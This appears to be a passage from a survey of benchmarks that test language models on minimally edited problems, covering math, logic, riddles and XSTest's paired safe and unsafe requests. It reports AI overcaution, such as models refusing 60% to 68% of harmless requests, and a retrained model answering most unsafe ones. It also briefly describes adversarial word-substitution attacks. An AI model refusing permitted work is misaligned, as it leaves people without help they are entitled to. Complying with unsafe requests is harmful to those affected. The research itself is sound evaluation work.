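*MATH-Perturb* (Huang, Guo and colleagues, 2025) starts from 279 of the hardest problems in a collection based on American school competitions. Twelve doctoral students wrote two new versions of each, changing as little text as possible. After a simple edit, the original solution method still works, while after a hard edit it fails. Both edits change the answer, so even under a simple edit a model should keep its method but not its output.

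In one of the problems, ten people sit at a round table, three of them are picked at random, and the question is how likely they are to be in consecutive seats. There are 120 possible groups and 10 of them are consecutive, so the answer is 1/12. In the hard version, the three give presentations in a set order, and the question is how likely it is that the first sat next to the second and the second next to the third. This requires three consecutive seats with the second presenter in the middle, which is true of a third of consecutive groups, so the answer is 1/36. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a model from 2024, got this right in half of 20 attempts. In 30% of its failures, it treated the new condition as the old one and answered 1/12.

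All 18 models did worse on the hard edits. OpenAI's o1-mini scored 94% on the originals, 95% on the simple edits and 78% on the hard ones, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 65%, 58% and 39%. These scores are out of date, and the drop is partly due to difficulty, because the hard versions were designed to need more advanced mathematics. Huang and colleagues therefore read 20 wrong solutions to problems whose easier versions the model had solved. They estimated that about 40% of o1-mini's errors and 25% of Claude 3.5 Sonnet's came from reusing the original problem's method or assumptions.

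For most models, fewer than 10% of errors on the hard edits repeated the original answer. A model can apply the old method to the edited problem and get a new wrong number, so counting repeated answers would miss such errors. Giving models the original problem and its solution as a worked example helped with some hard edits and misled them on others. For most models, the net gain was under five points.

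### Both kinds of edit in one test

Thatikonda, Buntine and Shareghi (2026), in *Beyond Surface Forms*, applied both kinds of edit to logic problems. Their program swaps one logical operator, such as "or" for "and", and a solver works out whether the answer is still the same. The two kinds of edit look alike on the page, so awkward wording cannot easily explain a difference between them. On a set of deduction problems called FOLIO, the results for four of the seven models were:

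| Model | Change in accuracy, answer unchanged | Change in accuracy, answer changed | Old answer repeated after it changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 27B | +3.6 points | −23.3 points | 28% |
| Llama 3 8B | +5.3 points | −21.3 points | 42% |
| Qwen3 4B | −0.1 points | −22.7 points | 16% |
| Phi-4 Mini | −0.5 points | −4.7 points | 23% |

Judged by the first column alone, all four models look robust. Some of the repeated answers probably occurred by chance, since these problems have only a few possible answers. Thatikonda and colleagues attribute Qwen's losses more to difficulty than to reliance on the original. All the models they tested were small.

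Larger models showed a similar weakness on riddles. In *The Riddle Riddle*, Fascendini, McGregor and colleagues (2026) changed a few words in each of 30 well-known riddles to remove the trick. In one original, a cowboy rides into town on Sunday, stays one night and rides out on Sunday, which is possible because Sunday is the horse's name. In the edited version, he rides out on Monday, so the ordinary reading makes sense.

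Nine models correctly answered an average of 84.9% of the original riddles and 50.7% of the edited ones. A hundred people did better on the edited riddles, averaging 80.5% against 50.5% on the originals. In about nine out of ten of the models' errors on the edited riddles, they answered as if the trick were still there. Claude Opus 4.6 fell from 99% to 30% and GPT-5.4 from 91% to 44%, but Gemini 3.1 Pro only fell from 98% to 91%, so not all models of that generation share the failure. Every model ran without its extended reasoning mode, which might have prevented many of these mistakes.

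They also gave each model the first 40% of every original riddle and asked it to recite the rest word for word. The better a model could recite a riddle, the more likely it was to solve the original and the less likely it was to solve the edited version. Memorising the answer at x therefore helped the model at x but hurt it at a nearby z with a different answer.

Probability puzzles show the same pattern. In *How reliable are LLMs when it comes to playing dice?* (2026), accuracy fell by more than 20% on average when new wording disguised a classic puzzle but left its structure intact, which is a failure of constancy. Several models also failed on fidelity by giving the famous answer, "switch", to a version of the Monty Hall problem in which switching is wrong.

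### Paired requests and needless refusal

Chatbots should refuse some requests, and a few words can separate these from harmless ones. *XSTest* (Röttger, Kirk and colleagues, 2023) contains 250 safe requests that sound dangerous, such as how to kill a Python process (stop a computer program). It also contains 200 unsafe counterparts made with minimal edits, such as replacing the program with a person. A model that refuses both requests in a pair is constant but wrong about the safe one.

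The table counts partial refusals as refusals. The first three rows are from 2023. The fourth is a model from *Safe Transformer* (2026) that classifies each request as safe or unsafe before answering. The last is a version of Qwen3.5-27B that *PsychoSafe* (2026) trained to refuse in a more psychologically informed way.

| Model | Safe requests refused | Unsafe requests refused |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 70B with its original instructions | 60% | 100% |
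| Mistral 7B without safety instructions | 2% | 36% |
| GPT-4 | 8% | 99.5% |
| Safe Transformer | 68% | 99.5% |
| Qwen3.5-27B after PsychoSafe training | 4% | 17% |

Either column alone can be misleading. The Safe Transformer model answered only one of the 200 unsafe requests, but it refused about 170 of the 250 safe ones. It must therefore have refused both members of the pair for about two thirds of the safe requests. The retrained Qwen model rarely refused a safe request, but for at least 157 of the 200 unsafe requests it answered both the request and its safe counterpart. Before the retraining, it refused 59% of the unsafe requests.

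Röttger and colleagues blame needless refusal on models that react to single words such as "kill" instead of reading the whole request. Making such a model generally more cautious makes the problem worse. In *Steer2Edit* (2026), pushing an old Llama 2 model towards safety raised its average safety score from 50% to 80% and its refusal rate on about 1,000 borderline but safe requests from 60% to 76%. A more targeted change to the model's components reached 88% safety with 66% needless refusals, so some of the added refusals were avoidable.

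*Safety for Whom?* (2026) pairs requests about the same event or institution, one for a factual explanation and the other for persuasion that the model should decline to write. Adding these pairs to the training data sharply reduced needless refusals, while refusals of the targeted requests stayed high. As with the antonyms, the model needed examples in which a small edit changes the right response.

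### Who supplies the truth after an edit

A constancy test can reuse the original answer, but someone has to check that the edit preserved it. A fidelity test needs a new answer for every edited item. Researchers can get these answers from a solver for the logic problems, and by running the program for questions about what a program will do. *ReverseMath* (2026) hides one number in a problem, reveals the original answer and asks for the hidden number, so the new answer is already known. A second model checks that only one solution exists.

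Where no such method exists, researchers increasingly ask language models to judge the edits, and the judges disagree. *Decodability Is Not Validity* (2026) had two models judge whether edits kept a given property of a text and changed only what they were meant to change. Their agreement ranged from 0.06 to 0.55, on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect. One judge accepted 88% to 97% of a set of harmless control edits, and the other accepted only 44% to 72%. When judges disagree about which edits belong in the ball, a model's score depends partly on which judge is used.

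*Apples to Apples?* (2026) points out that even a good paraphrase rarely means exactly the same as the original. The difference hardly matters for arithmetic, but it can matter for the tone of a review. For refusals, the right answer depends on a policy, and Röttger and colleagues claim only that models should refuse the unsafe requests in their dataset in most applications. A developer with stricter rules would label some of the pairs differently.

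### Averages over chosen edits

R^E and R^C measure the worst case in each ball, but most of the tests above measure the error rate on edits that researchers chose in advance. Suppose a model correctly answers 19 out of 20 rewordings of every problem. Its average accuracy is 95%, but an adversary who can pick the rewording can make it fail on every problem.

Averages can also hide gains and losses that cancel out. In *perturber* (2026), replacing words with easily confused ones changed about fifty answers per model but left every model's accuracy almost unchanged. *The Wording Effect* (2026) therefore reports gains and losses separately. Consistency on a contrast set comes closer to the worst case, because one error fails the whole set, but a set usually has only a few members.

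The formal definitions also treat h as a fixed function, whereas chatbots usually choose their words partly at random. Fascendini and colleagues asked each riddle ten times and averaged the results. A user who can resubmit the same question until the model answers incorrectly doesn't need to edit it.

The synonym attacks by Chen and colleagues are closer to a real adversary, because they search for the substitutions that most harm a particular model. But they still try only a small fraction of the 9.8 million versions of a ten-word sentence.
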